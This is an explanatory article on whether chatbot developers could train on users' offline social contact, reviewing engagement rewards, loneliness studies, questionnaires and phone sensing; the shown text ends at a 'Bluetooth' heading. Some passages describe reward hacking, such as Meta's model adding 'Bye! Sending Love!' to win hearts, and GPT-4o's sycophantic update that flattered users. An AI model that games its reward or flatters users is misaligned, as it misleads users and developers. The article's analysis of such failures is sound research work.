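# Tracking users' offline social activity as a reward signal for conversational AI

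## Why a chatbot developer might measure users' human contact

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and give advice, while companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, play a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Developers train both kinds to score well on some measure of a good reply, nearly always one taken from the conversation itself, such as whether the user liked the answer or kept typing. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have linked heavy chatbot use to less time spent with other people. A developer concerned about that link could also measure whether users keep up their human contact, using questionnaires, short questions sent during the day, or phone sensors.

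Human contact here means face-to-face contact, the kind chatbot researchers have mostly asked about, though the term can also cover phone calls and texts. Isolation is having little contact, while loneliness is feeling that one's contact falls short of what one wants. A person can easily be isolated without being lonely, or the reverse.

### How a reward signal changes what a chatbot writes

A chatbot starts as a language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that they use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works. The model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated, and the training software adjusts the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the others less likely. Many thousands of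 these rounds change how the model responds.

The rating is the reward signal, the number that training pushes the model to increase. Training does this by changing the model's policy, which is its way of choosing what to say. Developers usually combine several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the result, and give each a weight. The weights matter as much as the signals, because training will trade a lower score on one signal for a higher score on another.

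Developers can't directly compute how good an answer is, so every reward signal is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they care about. The most common proxy is human preference. Annotators pick the better of two replies to the same message, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Usually, the reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point higher. Once the reward model predicts people's choices reasonably well, it can rate millions of replies without anyone having to read them.

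### Ratings, engagement and the closed app

Annotators are expensive and may not want what users want, so companies also use signals from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but that was enough to train a reward model that estimates how likely a reply is to get one. When the team gave this estimate a substantial weight in training, users left 28% more hearts. The model also became more bubbly and its helpfulness scores slipped. With too much weight on the estimate, it began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and the model had learned to produce the warm ending without the conversation that would normally lead to it.

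Engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, is the other usual source. Developers have used it as a training target since at least 2023, when *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues) reported tests on the companion app Chai. The researchers labeled a reply as engaging if the user answered it, and tried similar labels based on star ratings and on the button that asks for a new reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies each time and sent the one scored highest by a reward model trained on these labels. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users stayed with the app.

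That was an early model on a small company's app, but Meta has since trained social chatbots with the stated goal of engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of these chatbots, eight of which the company released on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web from July 2024. Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. To help pick training examples, the team also used a model that predicted whether the user would continue within ten minutes. In week-long A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new model and others keep the old one, seven of the eight releases raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

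With these labels, a developer can't distinguish a user's evening with friends from an evening alone, because both appear as a gap in the log. If a reply prompts someone to stop chatting and call their sister, and they don't answer within ten minutes, Chai's simplest rule gives the reply a zero, the same score as if they had left out of boredom. A thumbs-up or a heart doesn't show whether the call happened either, because the user gives it before making the call.

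OpenAI met one version of this problem in April 2025, when it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. Small A/B tests had looked good because the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and later wrote that the tests had lacked the right signals. A few months after the update, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, that less time in the product often means it worked, and that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. The company also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. According to The Decoder, summarizing reporting by the New York Times, daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's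 key measures of success. A return rate records whether a user starts another conversation, but not what happens to them in between.

### The chain from a message to a changed policy

To train on human contact, a developer has to connect five things:

message → user's later behavior → measurement → reward → changed policy

Suppose a user asks how to move a sofa alone on Saturday. The chatbot could explain how to use furniture sliders and lifting straps. It could also add that moving the sofa with someone else would be safer, and ask whether there is anyone she could call. On Sunday the app asks how many people she spent time with over the weekend and uses the number she reports as a reward signal. If users who get replies that suggest finding help tend to report more contact, training makes such replies more common.

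Each arrow is a separate claim, and the proposal needs all of them to be true. The reply has to affect what she does. The measurement has to detect that effect among all the other reasons one weekend is more sociable than the next. The reward has to be credited to the right message out of the dozens she received that week. Han and colleagues found that their reward model could predict hearts very well, but they warn that signals that are very long-term, or that don't depend on a particular reply, can be much harder to model. Contact is likely to be both. Finally, the new policy has to raise the number by increasing contact, but a model could perhaps find its own equivalent of "Bye! Sending Love!" that raises the number without doing so.

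### What happens to contact when people stop using AI

A chatbot developer might measure users' human contact to check for social displacement, which occurs when a technology takes up time that people would otherwise have spent with others, or meets needs that others would have met. It is easy to see how a companion chatbot could do this. The effect is less obvious for an assistant that mostly helps with spreadsheets and recipes, which could increase or reduce human contact. It might speed up work and leave users more time in the evening for friends, or it might replace the colleague they would have asked for help and the small talk that came with it.

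Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by having people stop using AI assistants. Between May and July 2026 they enrolled 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84.4% of them mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each ChatGPT account for messages from other devices. Dolan (2026) explains in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the control group's day off made the study's aim harder to guess and was meant to keep the two groups from dropping out at different rates.

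Over the two weeks, in-person interactions rose by 0.183 standard deviations (SD) in the treatment group relative to the controls. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. Loneliness fell by 0.099 SD on a standard questionnaire and was still lower two weeks after people could use AI again.

The participants also answered 11 daily diary prompts, short questions about what had just happened. This method is called experience sampling or ecological momentary assessment. The treatment group again reported more interactions (0.153 SD), and the gap widened over the two weeks. The average difference in time spent socializing (0.130 SD) could have been due to chance, although that gap also grew. Neither hours worked nor mood changed detectably.

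Participants' own accounts partly fit the idea of displacement. When Zhao and colleagues asked the treatment group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. A larger share, 18.8%, described seeking more interaction in general, and 42.3% reported little or no change. Those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had a bigger drop in loneliness, but minutes of use per day made no difference. Time in the app may therefore be a poor proxy for displacement.

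These estimates may be biased. The social outcomes are all self-reported, and participants knew whether they had given up ChatGPT. Someone who gave it up after hearing that chatbots make people lonely might notice, or remember, more lunches with colleagues. The treatment group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the controls. Probably for that reason, and despite the one-day design, 85.9% of the treatment group finished but only 74.3% of the controls did. If the controls who quit were busier and more sociable than those who stayed, the two-week break would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for measured characteristics.

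The team also planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, and both headline effects are well below that. When a study of limited size finds a small effect that barely reaches statistical significance, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Still, it seems fair to read the effects as probably real but small, because the comparison was randomized, the questionnaires and diary prompts point the same way, and displacement predicts what happened.

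The trial also gives developers no direct evidence about whether training an assistant to write differently would change users' human contact at all. Participants lost the assistant altogether, which is a much stronger intervention than changing some of what it writes.

### Companion users over a year, and a trial that changed the chatbot

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, whose chatbot use is more openly social, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more reported less time with other people in person. The standardized coefficients ran from −0.14 to −0.17, so someone one standard deviation higher on one of these measures was about a seventh to a sixth of a standard deviation lower on in-person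 time. People who spent less time with others in person also tended to have lower well-being.

The authors interpret this as displacement, and they may be right. But they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, along with the chatbot use that supposedly reduced it. Without a figure from the year before, nobody can tell whether chatbot use reduced people's time with others or whether they turned to chatbots because they already had less company. A move to a new city or a long illness could also lead someone to see fewer people and use chatbots more. The two surveys do show that heavy use at the start of the year predicted heavy use at the end.

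Almost 63% of the original participants also did not complete the second survey, many because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively at the start than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but they acknowledge that it cannot account for differences they did not observe.

An older trial comes closest to what training would do, because it varied the chatbot's manner while everyone kept using it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint MIT and OpenAI project, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) and a kind of topic (personal,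 impersonal, or free choice).

According to the revised abstract, the assigned conditions had no significant effects. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some, such as less loneliness among people who used voice, but only after adjusting for minutes of use. The conditions had affected those minutes, which averaged 6.16 a day for people with the engaging voice and 4.35 for people with text. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can reintroduce the biases that random assignment removes, so the revised result is more reliable.

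People who spent more time per day with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and socialized less with family and friends, even after accounting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a person whose month is going badly may well talk longer. Socializing also fell slightly across the whole sample. The season could have caused that drop, and the trial had no group without a chatbot that could rule this out.

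The more awkward finding for the proposal is that changing the chatbot's voice and the conversation topic had no detectable effect on users' contact with other people. The proposal could still work, since none of the conditions was designed to encourage contact, average use was just over five minutes a day, and a chatbot that asked about the people in a user's life might do better. But none of the three studies tested such a chatbot, so the evidence that chatbots can displace contact is much firmer than the evidence that a better-trained chatbot would restore it.

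Zhao and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers should judge assistants partly by how they shape people's opportunities to connect, and Zhang and colleagues object to engagement as the main objective for companion chatbots on similar grounds. Other researchers have proposed training for users' long-term well-being in general. Contact is more concrete than well-being, since a person either had lunch with somebody or ate alone. But the amount of contact to detect is small, training could reward a model for faking it, and tracking it records the private lives of both users and the people they meet, who never agreed to be tracked. It is therefore unclear whether a developer can measure contact well enough, and safely enough, to train on.

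## Choosing what to count and asking users about it

Researchers define contact in different ways, so a developer has to choose a definition before measuring anything. *Comparison of three methods for ascertainment of contact information*, a study of encounters that could spread respiratory infections, had 65 adults record every conversational exchange of at least three words and every touch of skin. *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context* had 15 students record only interactions that lasted more than five minutes and had both people's attention, though texting back and forth qualified. Under the mood study's definition, unlike the infection study's, ten minutes of texting with a brother would count but a few words with a bus driver would not.

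### People, hours and feelings

The unit matters as much as the definition. Suppose one user spends all of Saturday at home with her husband, while another chats with eight neighbors and stallholders at a market for forty minutes and is alone for the rest of the day. The first has more hours of contact, but the second has seen more people and probably a greater variety of ties (kinds of relationship, such as relatives, colleagues and neighbors). Hours depend heavily on who lives with whom, which a chatbot can hardly change. A count of people is more likely to change when somebody accepts an invitation, but it counts a stallholder and a sister equally.

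The evidence is mixed on which kinds of social contact do people the most good. *Is Well-Being Associated With the Quantity and Quality of Social Interactions?* (Sun, Harris and Vazire, 2020) describes a diary study in which people felt happier with those close to them, and a laboratory experiment in which talking to a stranger left people as happy as talking to their romantic partner.

Their own study compared the amount of contact with its quality. For a week, 256 students answered questions four times a day about whether they were with others, how deep the conversation was and how they felt. They also wore an Electronically Activated Recorder, which records short snippets of sound, and observers rated the same moments from the audio. Students who interacted more were happier and felt more connected, according to both their own reports and the observers' ratings. Deeper conversations were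 also associated with greater well-being, but the link was larger and more consistent when the students rated the conversations themselves. A student in a good mood may well give higher ratings to both her conversations and her well-being, which would inflate the link. The amount of contact is therefore the more reliable target, although it doesn't distinguish good interactions from dull ones.

Developers also have to decide whether remote contact counts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl's analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people wore the recorder. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or 28% in all. Pfeifer suspects that people now type some of those words. Measuring only spoken contact would count that shift as a loss, but adding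 every message to the same total would hide it. Pfeifer also thinks typed conversations build less trust, which is a reason to record in-person and remote contact separately. With a single total, a model could raise the score by getting users to replace visits with texts.

Rewarding lower loneliness instead of more offline contact would reflect the user's own view of whether she has enough company. But it could also train the model to replace her friends, because a chatbot can reduce loneliness by being pleasant company itself. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each day's session with a chatbot. Loneliness is more useful as a second measure, to catch cases where contact rises but the user feels no better.

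### One year of surveys, two findings

The choice of measure can also change what a study finds. Folk and Dunn (2026, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. In total, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

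The surveys included a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and a broader measure of social connection. People who increased their social chatbot use tended to report more isolation four months later. On the broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a change in technology use probably would not alter quickly. That is plausible, but chance could also explain the difference between the two results. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and finding a significant effect on one measure but not on another does not establish that the two effects differ. A researcher studying the same people in the same year would have reported harm using only the single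 question, but none using only the broader measure. A developer should therefore choose the measure before seeing any results.

For training, answers about recent feelings are useful because they can change within weeks, but they also reflect bad moods and bad nights. Scores on a more stable scale are less noisy but may not change before the developer has to update the model. Neither measure counts social contact, so neither can show whether chatbot users saw fewer people.

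### Whose target?

A developer can reward a user's level of contact or the change in it. The level mostly reflects the user's circumstances. A teacher with a large family will outscore a remote worker who has just moved to a new city, regardless of what the chatbot writes. Subtracting each user's starting score removes that difference but adds error. If two reports have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of *e*, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × *e*, about 41% larger.

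With either choice, the company takes a view on how sociable its users should be, and many people would say that this is none of its business. A nurse who has talked to patients for twelve hours may want a silent evening. Sun and colleagues found that the links between contact and well-being were mostly similar for introverts and extraverts, but these were associations among students. Even if contact were proven to benefit people on average, a company could not infer from this what a particular nurse needs on a given evening.

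One reply is that users can set their own target. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial precedent, a test of the mental health chatbot Ash with 305 users. At the start, users named their top three goals and rated how important and how difficult each was. Six weeks later, 218 of them rated their progress. Of these, 33.5% said they had achieved their goals completely, 61.9% reported some progress and 4.6% none. The goals could be about anything, but the same procedure would work for "have dinner with friends once a week." The developer could then reward the chatbot for progress toward that goal and stop once the user reached it.

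This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Users usually share one model, so training it on those who set social goals would also change the replies everyone else gets. The chatbot might still ask the nurse about her friends, even though she declined to set a goal.

The developer could penalize drops below a user's usual level of contact and give no credit for increases. This more modest aim would be easier to justify, because the company would not have to decide how much contact anyone needs. Leaving contact out of the reward doesn't make the product neutral, since a company that trains on return rates or session length already influences how people spend their time.

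### Questionnaires and diary prompts

The simplest way to find out about users' offline social contact is to ask them. Psychologists and gerontologists have tested many questionnaires for this, and which one is suitable depends on what is being counted.

The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, designed for older adults, measures the size of someone's active network. Three questions cover how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month, could talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. The other three cover the same for friends. The scale therefore counts remote contact as well as meetings in person. Each answer earns 0 to 5 points, for a total of 0 to 30, and researchers usually treat a score below 12 as a sign of isolation. The answers are in bands, such as "three or four" and "five to eight," so going from five friends to seven leaves the score unchanged.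 This makes the scale reasonable for finding isolated users but poorly suited to detecting a chatbot's effect over the past week.

The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures feelings rather than social contact, so someone who works in a crowded office can still score as lonely. The full version has 20 items. A popular short version has three, which cover how often a person feels that they lack companionship, feels left out, and feels isolated from others. The short version takes seconds to answer and avoids the word "lonely," which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves.

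The social interaction items of the Duke Social Support Index suit this kind of reward better because they cover recent behavior. In the version Hull and colleagues used, people report how many times a week they spent time with someone who does not live with them, talked to someone on the telephone, and attended meetings of clubs, religious groups or other groups. They also report how many people they can depend on or feel very close to. Excluding people who live with the user keeps time with a spouse from dominating the count.

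Diary prompts cover a few hours at a time. In *Daily Social Isolation Maps Onto Distinctive Features of Anhedonic Behavior*, participants received six surveys a day for four days and had 25 minutes to answer each one. In four short questions, they reported whether they had had any social interaction since the last survey, how long it lasted, how pleasant it was, and whether they had missed interacting with people. Each survey took one or two minutes.

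### Forgetting, looking good and getting tired

All of these instruments depend on memory, but to different degrees. Few people can count the friends they heard from last month, so they estimate from what is usual for them, which makes the Lubben answers stable but slow to reflect a change. The Duke items require a count over a week, and users are more likely to forget a chat in a stairwell than a scheduled dinner. With a diary prompt, the user only has to remember what has happened since lunch. The UCLA questions don't require counting, but a user's mood on the day can affect how she sums up the past few weeks.

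People also tend to give answers that make them look good. This is especially likely with the Lubben and Duke questions about close ties, because having nobody to call for help is embarrassing to admit. Reporting how many times they used the phone is less embarrassing. Diary prompts leave less room for a flattering summary, but a user who has answered "no interaction" five times in a row may still be tempted to count a brief exchange with a cashier. The risk is greater when the app has just encouraged her to see people, because she then knows which answer is preferred.

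Short questionnaires every few weeks tire people less than daily prompts, though a survey's length seems to matter more than its frequency. *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length* found that longer diary questionnaires made students feel more burdened and give fewer and worse answers, while more frequent prompts did not. A chatbot developer would therefore do better to ask one or two questions often than twenty at once.

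It matters which prompts people skip. A user at a lively dinner may ignore her phone, and the developer then loses data on an evening it wanted to record. The evidence on this is mildly reassuring. *Eavesdropping on Missing Data* (Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire, 2021) used the recorder to find out what 228 university students were doing when they missed a diary prompt. It coded 46 features of psychological interest in the recordings and found very little sign that any of them predicted a missed report.

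Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, studied a larger sample, 592 people, with more than 400 possible predictors from surveys and phone data. They could predict who would answer which prompt, and they treat this as a sign of bias. Their predictors included people's past behavior in the study. If some users simply answer less than others, the developer gets less data on those users, but their sociable evenings aren't necessarily missing more often than their other times. Participants in both studies had signed up for research, though. Chatbot users who haven't may skip prompts for other reasons, and a developer would have to check.

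The last problem is reactivity, which occurs when asking people about something changes it. A user who reports that she has no friends she can ask for help may feel worse, or may phone an old friend that evening. The call would be a real increase in social contact, but a developer could easily credit the chatbot for it when the questionnaire was the cause. Frequent diary prompts remind people of their social situation more often than a monthly scale does.

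Questions can affect reported loneliness too. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because people experienced the daily check-ins as caring. People also tend to report more negative feelings the first time they answer a set of questions than later, even if nothing in their lives has changed. Any product that surveys users when they sign up and again a month later should show some improvement from this alone. Developers can subtract these effects by having a control group answer the same questions on the same days.

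### Comparing answers with recordings

Researchers need a second record to find out how far people's answers depart from what happened. The Electronically Activated Recorder has supplied one since 2001. It switches on at random, for example five times an hour, without the wearer knowing when. According to *Cross-species conversations*, a study of how people talk to their pets, wearers stop being self-conscious about the device within two hours.

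Pauly, Lüscher and colleagues (2024), in *Using Wearables to Study Biopsychosocial Dynamics in Couples*, used smartwatches in a similar way with 11 Swiss couples, each with one partner who had type II diabetes. Over seven days, the watches made five-minute recordings, and after each one the partners answered questions about those five minutes. The partners noted personal contact in 75% of their reports, while raters heard them talking to each other in 60% of the recordings. The gap was far wider for support, which at least one partner reported giving or receiving 53% of the time but raters heard in only 6% of recordings.

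The ninefold difference has several possible explanations besides exaggeration by the couples. Their most common activity was watching television or listening to the radio, and couples can be in contact then without speaking. Raters can't hear someone carry in the shopping or put an arm around a partner. The researchers also counted support if either partner reported it, which raises the reported figure, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately well. The comparison does suggest that people and outside observers agree much better about whether two people were together than about whether one of them helped the other. A developer should probably ask "Did you spend time with anyone?" before asking "Did anyone support you?"

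Two diaries of the same day can also differ. In *Does Your Smartphone “Know” Your Social Life?*, 320 adults answered up to 20 diary questionnaires over two days and reconstructed each day afterward, while their phones logged calls, texts and signs of face-to-face contact. The three methods agreed closely on calls and texts but only partly on face-to-face interactions, and many interactions appeared in only one record. So none of the three can be used as the standard for correcting the others, and a developer who relies on only one will miss part of users' social lives.

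### Asking whether the app made the difference

A developer also wants to know whether the chatbot caused the contact, and there is a better way to find out than asking the user directly. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* (Elmer, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used both methods.

In one study, 25 people in Switzerland who had symptoms of depression and were looking for a therapist used a phone app for three weeks. The app prompted them six times a day to report their stress, loneliness and mood. From the fourth day, some answers triggered a suggestion to seek support. The app asked users to think about what kind of help they wanted, showed them a list of people they had recently interacted with, and gave them a tip on how to ask for help.

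Participants answered 85% of the prompts, and only 1.5% of their responses to a hidden attention check were careless. A company should not expect the same, because the researchers paid each person between 160 and 250 Swiss francs depending on how many surveys they completed, reminded them of this ten days in, and met them all in person. Even so, participants gave valid answers to only about nine of the 21 evening surveys on average.

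At the next prompt after a suggestion, the app asked, "did you ask others for support because of the app's advice?" On average, people said yes 29% of the time. The question covers both whether the user sought support and whether the app's advice was the reason. She knows whether she called her sister, but she can't know whether she would have called anyway, and people who feel bad often seek support without an app. A "no" could mean that she called nobody or that she called for her own reasons. Users can also tell from the wording which answer is hoped for. And since the question makes sense only after a suggestion, there is no rate without suggestions to compare the 29% with.

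Elmer and colleagues also included a neutral item, which asked participants at every prompt to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they had asked someone for support since the last questionnaire. Because the app randomly withheld some suggestions, the researchers could compare moments when a distressed user got one with similar moments when she did not. The average rating was 3.20 after a suggestion and 2.72 without one, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. This comparison estimates the suggestion's effect, which the "because of" question can't do.

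The estimate is still shaky. It only just reached statistical significance, and the test treated ratings from the same 25 people as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are. Randomization also doesn't remove users' wish to please. A user whom the app has just urged to seek support may give a higher rating than one who got no advice, even if both spent the afternoon alone. For a chatbot developer, the neutral question with randomly withheld advice is the better design, but it only estimates an effect on users' answers, and the developer also has to allow for the model influencing those answers.

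The trial also bears on who should set the target. The app used three rules to decide when to make a suggestion. Two relied on distress scores, and people sought support after 22% or 23% of those suggestions. The third applied when the user had just said that talking to someone would help, and people sought support after 43% of those. People who say they want to talk are presumably readier to do so, so the wording of the suggestion may explain little of the difference. Still, the result means a chatbot could wait for users to express a wish for company and lose less than one might fear.

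### Hinge's question about dates

At least one company has fed users' reports of offline meetings into an algorithm for years. In 2018, the dating app Hinge launched a feature called "We Met." A few days after two people exchange phone numbers, the app asks each of them whether they went on a date and whether the other person is the type they would like to see again. If a user answers no to the second question, Hinge takes that into account when it recommends new people. At the launch, Hinge's chief executive, Justin McLeod, told CNN that ideally every first date on Hinge would be a good one.

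Without this question, Hinge, like a chatbot developer, would not see what happens offline. Two people who stop messaging may have met and fallen in love, or they may have lost interest. The question avoids several problems with self-report. A first date is a distinct event that people remember a few days later, and the user is asked about only one named person. She also has a reason to be honest, because a false answer would get her worse recommendations. The company promises not to show the feedback to the other person, which makes it easier to admit that a date was bad. In principle, Hinge could also compare the two people's answers.

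Little of this carries over to a general chatbot. When a user asks for help with a sofa, there is no meeting to ask about later, and nobody else to confirm that one took place. She also gains little from answering accurately unless the chatbot uses her answer to help her. Hinge also uses the answers to choose whom to recommend, while a chatbot developer would use them to change how the model talks to people. The closest equivalent would be a chatbot that followed up only on plans the user had mentioned, such as a dinner she wanted help organizing. That would give fewer but probably more accurate reports, and it would leave out users who make no plans, who may have the least company.

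### Ash's questionnaires and the company's slide

The trial of Ash is closer to what a chatbot developer would do, because the app itself surveyed its users about their social lives. Hull and colleagues used ads on Meta's platforms to recruit people with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety, and surveyed them at the start and after two, four, six and ten weeks. The app presented the surveys as a way to reflect and track progress.

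All the social measures improved. People went from spending time with someone from outside their household 1.43 times a week to 2.05 times by week ten, and from 1.98 phone conversations a week to 2.41. Attendance at group meetings rose from 0.44 to 0.57 times a week, which could have been chance. The gains on the Duke items ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 standard deviations, and loneliness fell by 0.60 standard deviations.

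The trial had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of this Ash caused. People often sign up for a mental health app when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better and gone out more ten weeks later without it. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that symptoms dropped by more than the usual placebo effect for digital treatments, which they put at 0.28 standard deviations. That argument is much weaker for social contact, because the gains on the Duke items were about as large as the placebo effect or smaller, except for the gain in in-person meetings, which was only slightly larger.

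The tenth-week figures also come from only 160 of the 305 users. If people whose social lives had not improved were more likely to stop answering, the averages would rise for that reason alone. Hull and colleagues found that age, income, symptoms and similar characteristics did not significantly predict who stopped, but they did not check whether contact did. They also discarded 563 of 1,808 initial records as potentially fraudulent, including those of people who rushed through the questions or missed an instruction to type "Yes" below a nonsense statement about gasoline. A company that trained on such answers would need similar filters.

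Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, later summarized the study for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a slide that is much more positive than the paper.

| Closest measure in the paper | Hull and colleagues, start to week ten | Slingshot AI's slide |
|---|---|---|
| People the user can depend on or feels very close to | 1.84 to 2.18 | One new relationship to rely on |
| Times a week with someone from outside the household | 1.43 to 2.05 | 50% added another weekly outing |
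| Loneliness on the four-item UCLA scale | 11.97 to 10.68 | 72% became less lonely |
| Perceived social support | 43.22 to 50.46 | 75% felt more socially connected |

The largest discrepancy is in the top row, since the average user gained about a third of a person to depend on rather than a whole one. The company may have calculated the figure differently, for example as the typical gain among users who gained anyone, but the slide doesn't include the method. The weekly outing is easier to reconcile with the paper, where the average rose by 0.62 meetings a week, although a friend's visit to the user's home would count as a meeting but hardly as an outing.

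The percentages have a different weakness. Answers to these questions vary from one survey to the next even when nothing has changed, so many users will report less loneliness by chance, and about as many will report more. This makes the 72% hard to interpret without the share who got lonelier. The paper also reports a less encouraging result about how many people benefited. When the researchers grouped users by their combined changes in depression, anxiety, social support and activity, the largest group, at 48.2%, was the one they called non-responders.

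Two of the paper's four authors work for Slingshot AI, another holds shares in it, and the company partly funded the research, all of which the authors disclose. The company also told the FDA that it designs Ash to discourage very long use and encourage time with other people, so it may sincerely believe the slide. But a developer with a product to defend will often have several true figures to choose from and may be tempted to pick the most favorable. The same temptation would arise with a contact score used for training. A trial in which half the new users waited ten weeks for access while answering the same questions would have left much less room for that kind of selection.

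## Detecting human contact with phone sensors

Phones and watches can collect information related to human contact without questionnaires or diary prompts. Researchers call this passive sensing. They use the term digital phenotyping when they infer someone's behavior or mental state from the data.

Detecting human contact with a phone takes three steps. The phone records raw data, such as timestamped coordinates. Software condenses the data into features, such as the hours spent at home on Tuesday. A rule or a trained model then infers something from the features, for example that the user saw few people on Tuesday. The inference is the weakest step, because phone sensors don't record contact itself, only signals that often accompany it. A developer has to know when contact and these signals occur without each other.

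### Location

A phone's location data can provide a lot of detail. In *Identifying Behavioral Phenotypes of Loneliness and Social Isolation with Passive Sensing*, Doryab, Villalba and colleagues (2019) followed 160 first-year students at a Pennsylvania university through a 16-week semester. The students wore a Fitbit wristband and installed AWARE, a research app that recorded their location every ten minutes.

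The team's software estimated the phone's speed between readings. It classified the student as stationary at 1 km/h or less and grouped nearby stationary readings into places. It defined home as the place where the phone spent most nights between midnight and 6 a.m. It could then calculate time at home, the number of places a student visited often, the distance traveled, and how regularly the student's movements repeated every 24 hours.

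Another feature, location entropy, measures how evenly someone divides time among places. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. A user who spends half her time at home and half at the office has an entropy of 0.69. If she spends 90% of her time at home and 10% at the office, her entropy falls to 0.33.

None of these features measures whether another person is present. They make someone who goes to the cinema alone appear active and outgoing, and they miss a dinner at home with six friends. Doryab and colleagues tried to detect other people with the phone's microphone. They counted time in residential buildings or green spaces as social if it lasted at least 20 minutes and the microphone picked up voices or noise for at least 80% of it. A student alone in her room with the television on would meet these criteria. They also counted half an hour in an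 academic building without walking or phone use as studying, even though the student could have been talking with a friend.

Qirtas, Zafeiridi and colleagues (2022), in *Loneliness and Social Isolation Detection Using Passive Sensing Techniques*, reviewed 29 studies, seven of which looked at time spent at home or outside it. Six of the seven found a link with loneliness, and people who went out more were generally less lonely. But most of these studies were of older adults, and poor health can both keep people indoors and make them lonely. The link is therefore weak evidence that getting users out of the house would give them more company.

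### Calls and texts

A call log is better evidence, because a ten-minute call to a sister is contact, though remote. The log lists the time, length, direction and number of each call. Software can count the calls, the texts and the different people contacted, and add up the minutes. It can't tell personal calls from business calls without help, so Doryab and colleagues asked students for the phone numbers of the relatives and friends they contacted most. Many calls apparently went to people not on those lists. The team thinks this may be why call features averaged over the semester predicted loneliness no better than guessing.

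A bigger problem is that the call log misses many conversations. Haucke, Heinzel and Liu (2025), in *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, studied 280 adults in Germany for a week each. The participants averaged 13.6 minutes a day on ordinary phone calls and 29.5 minutes in messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Someone who calls her mother on WhatsApp every evening can still have an empty call log. The phone may record that WhatsApp was open for 20 minutes, but she could have been on a call, typing to a friend, or reading a group chat without replying.

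The log also includes calls that few people would count as social, such as half an hour on hold with an insurance company. This may help explain why the studies Qirtas and colleagues reviewed had conflicting results on calls and loneliness. In one, the loneliest older adult received 40% as many calls as the least lonely. In another, the number of calls had no significant link to loneliness, although people who made longer calls were slightly less lonely.

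### Bluetooth

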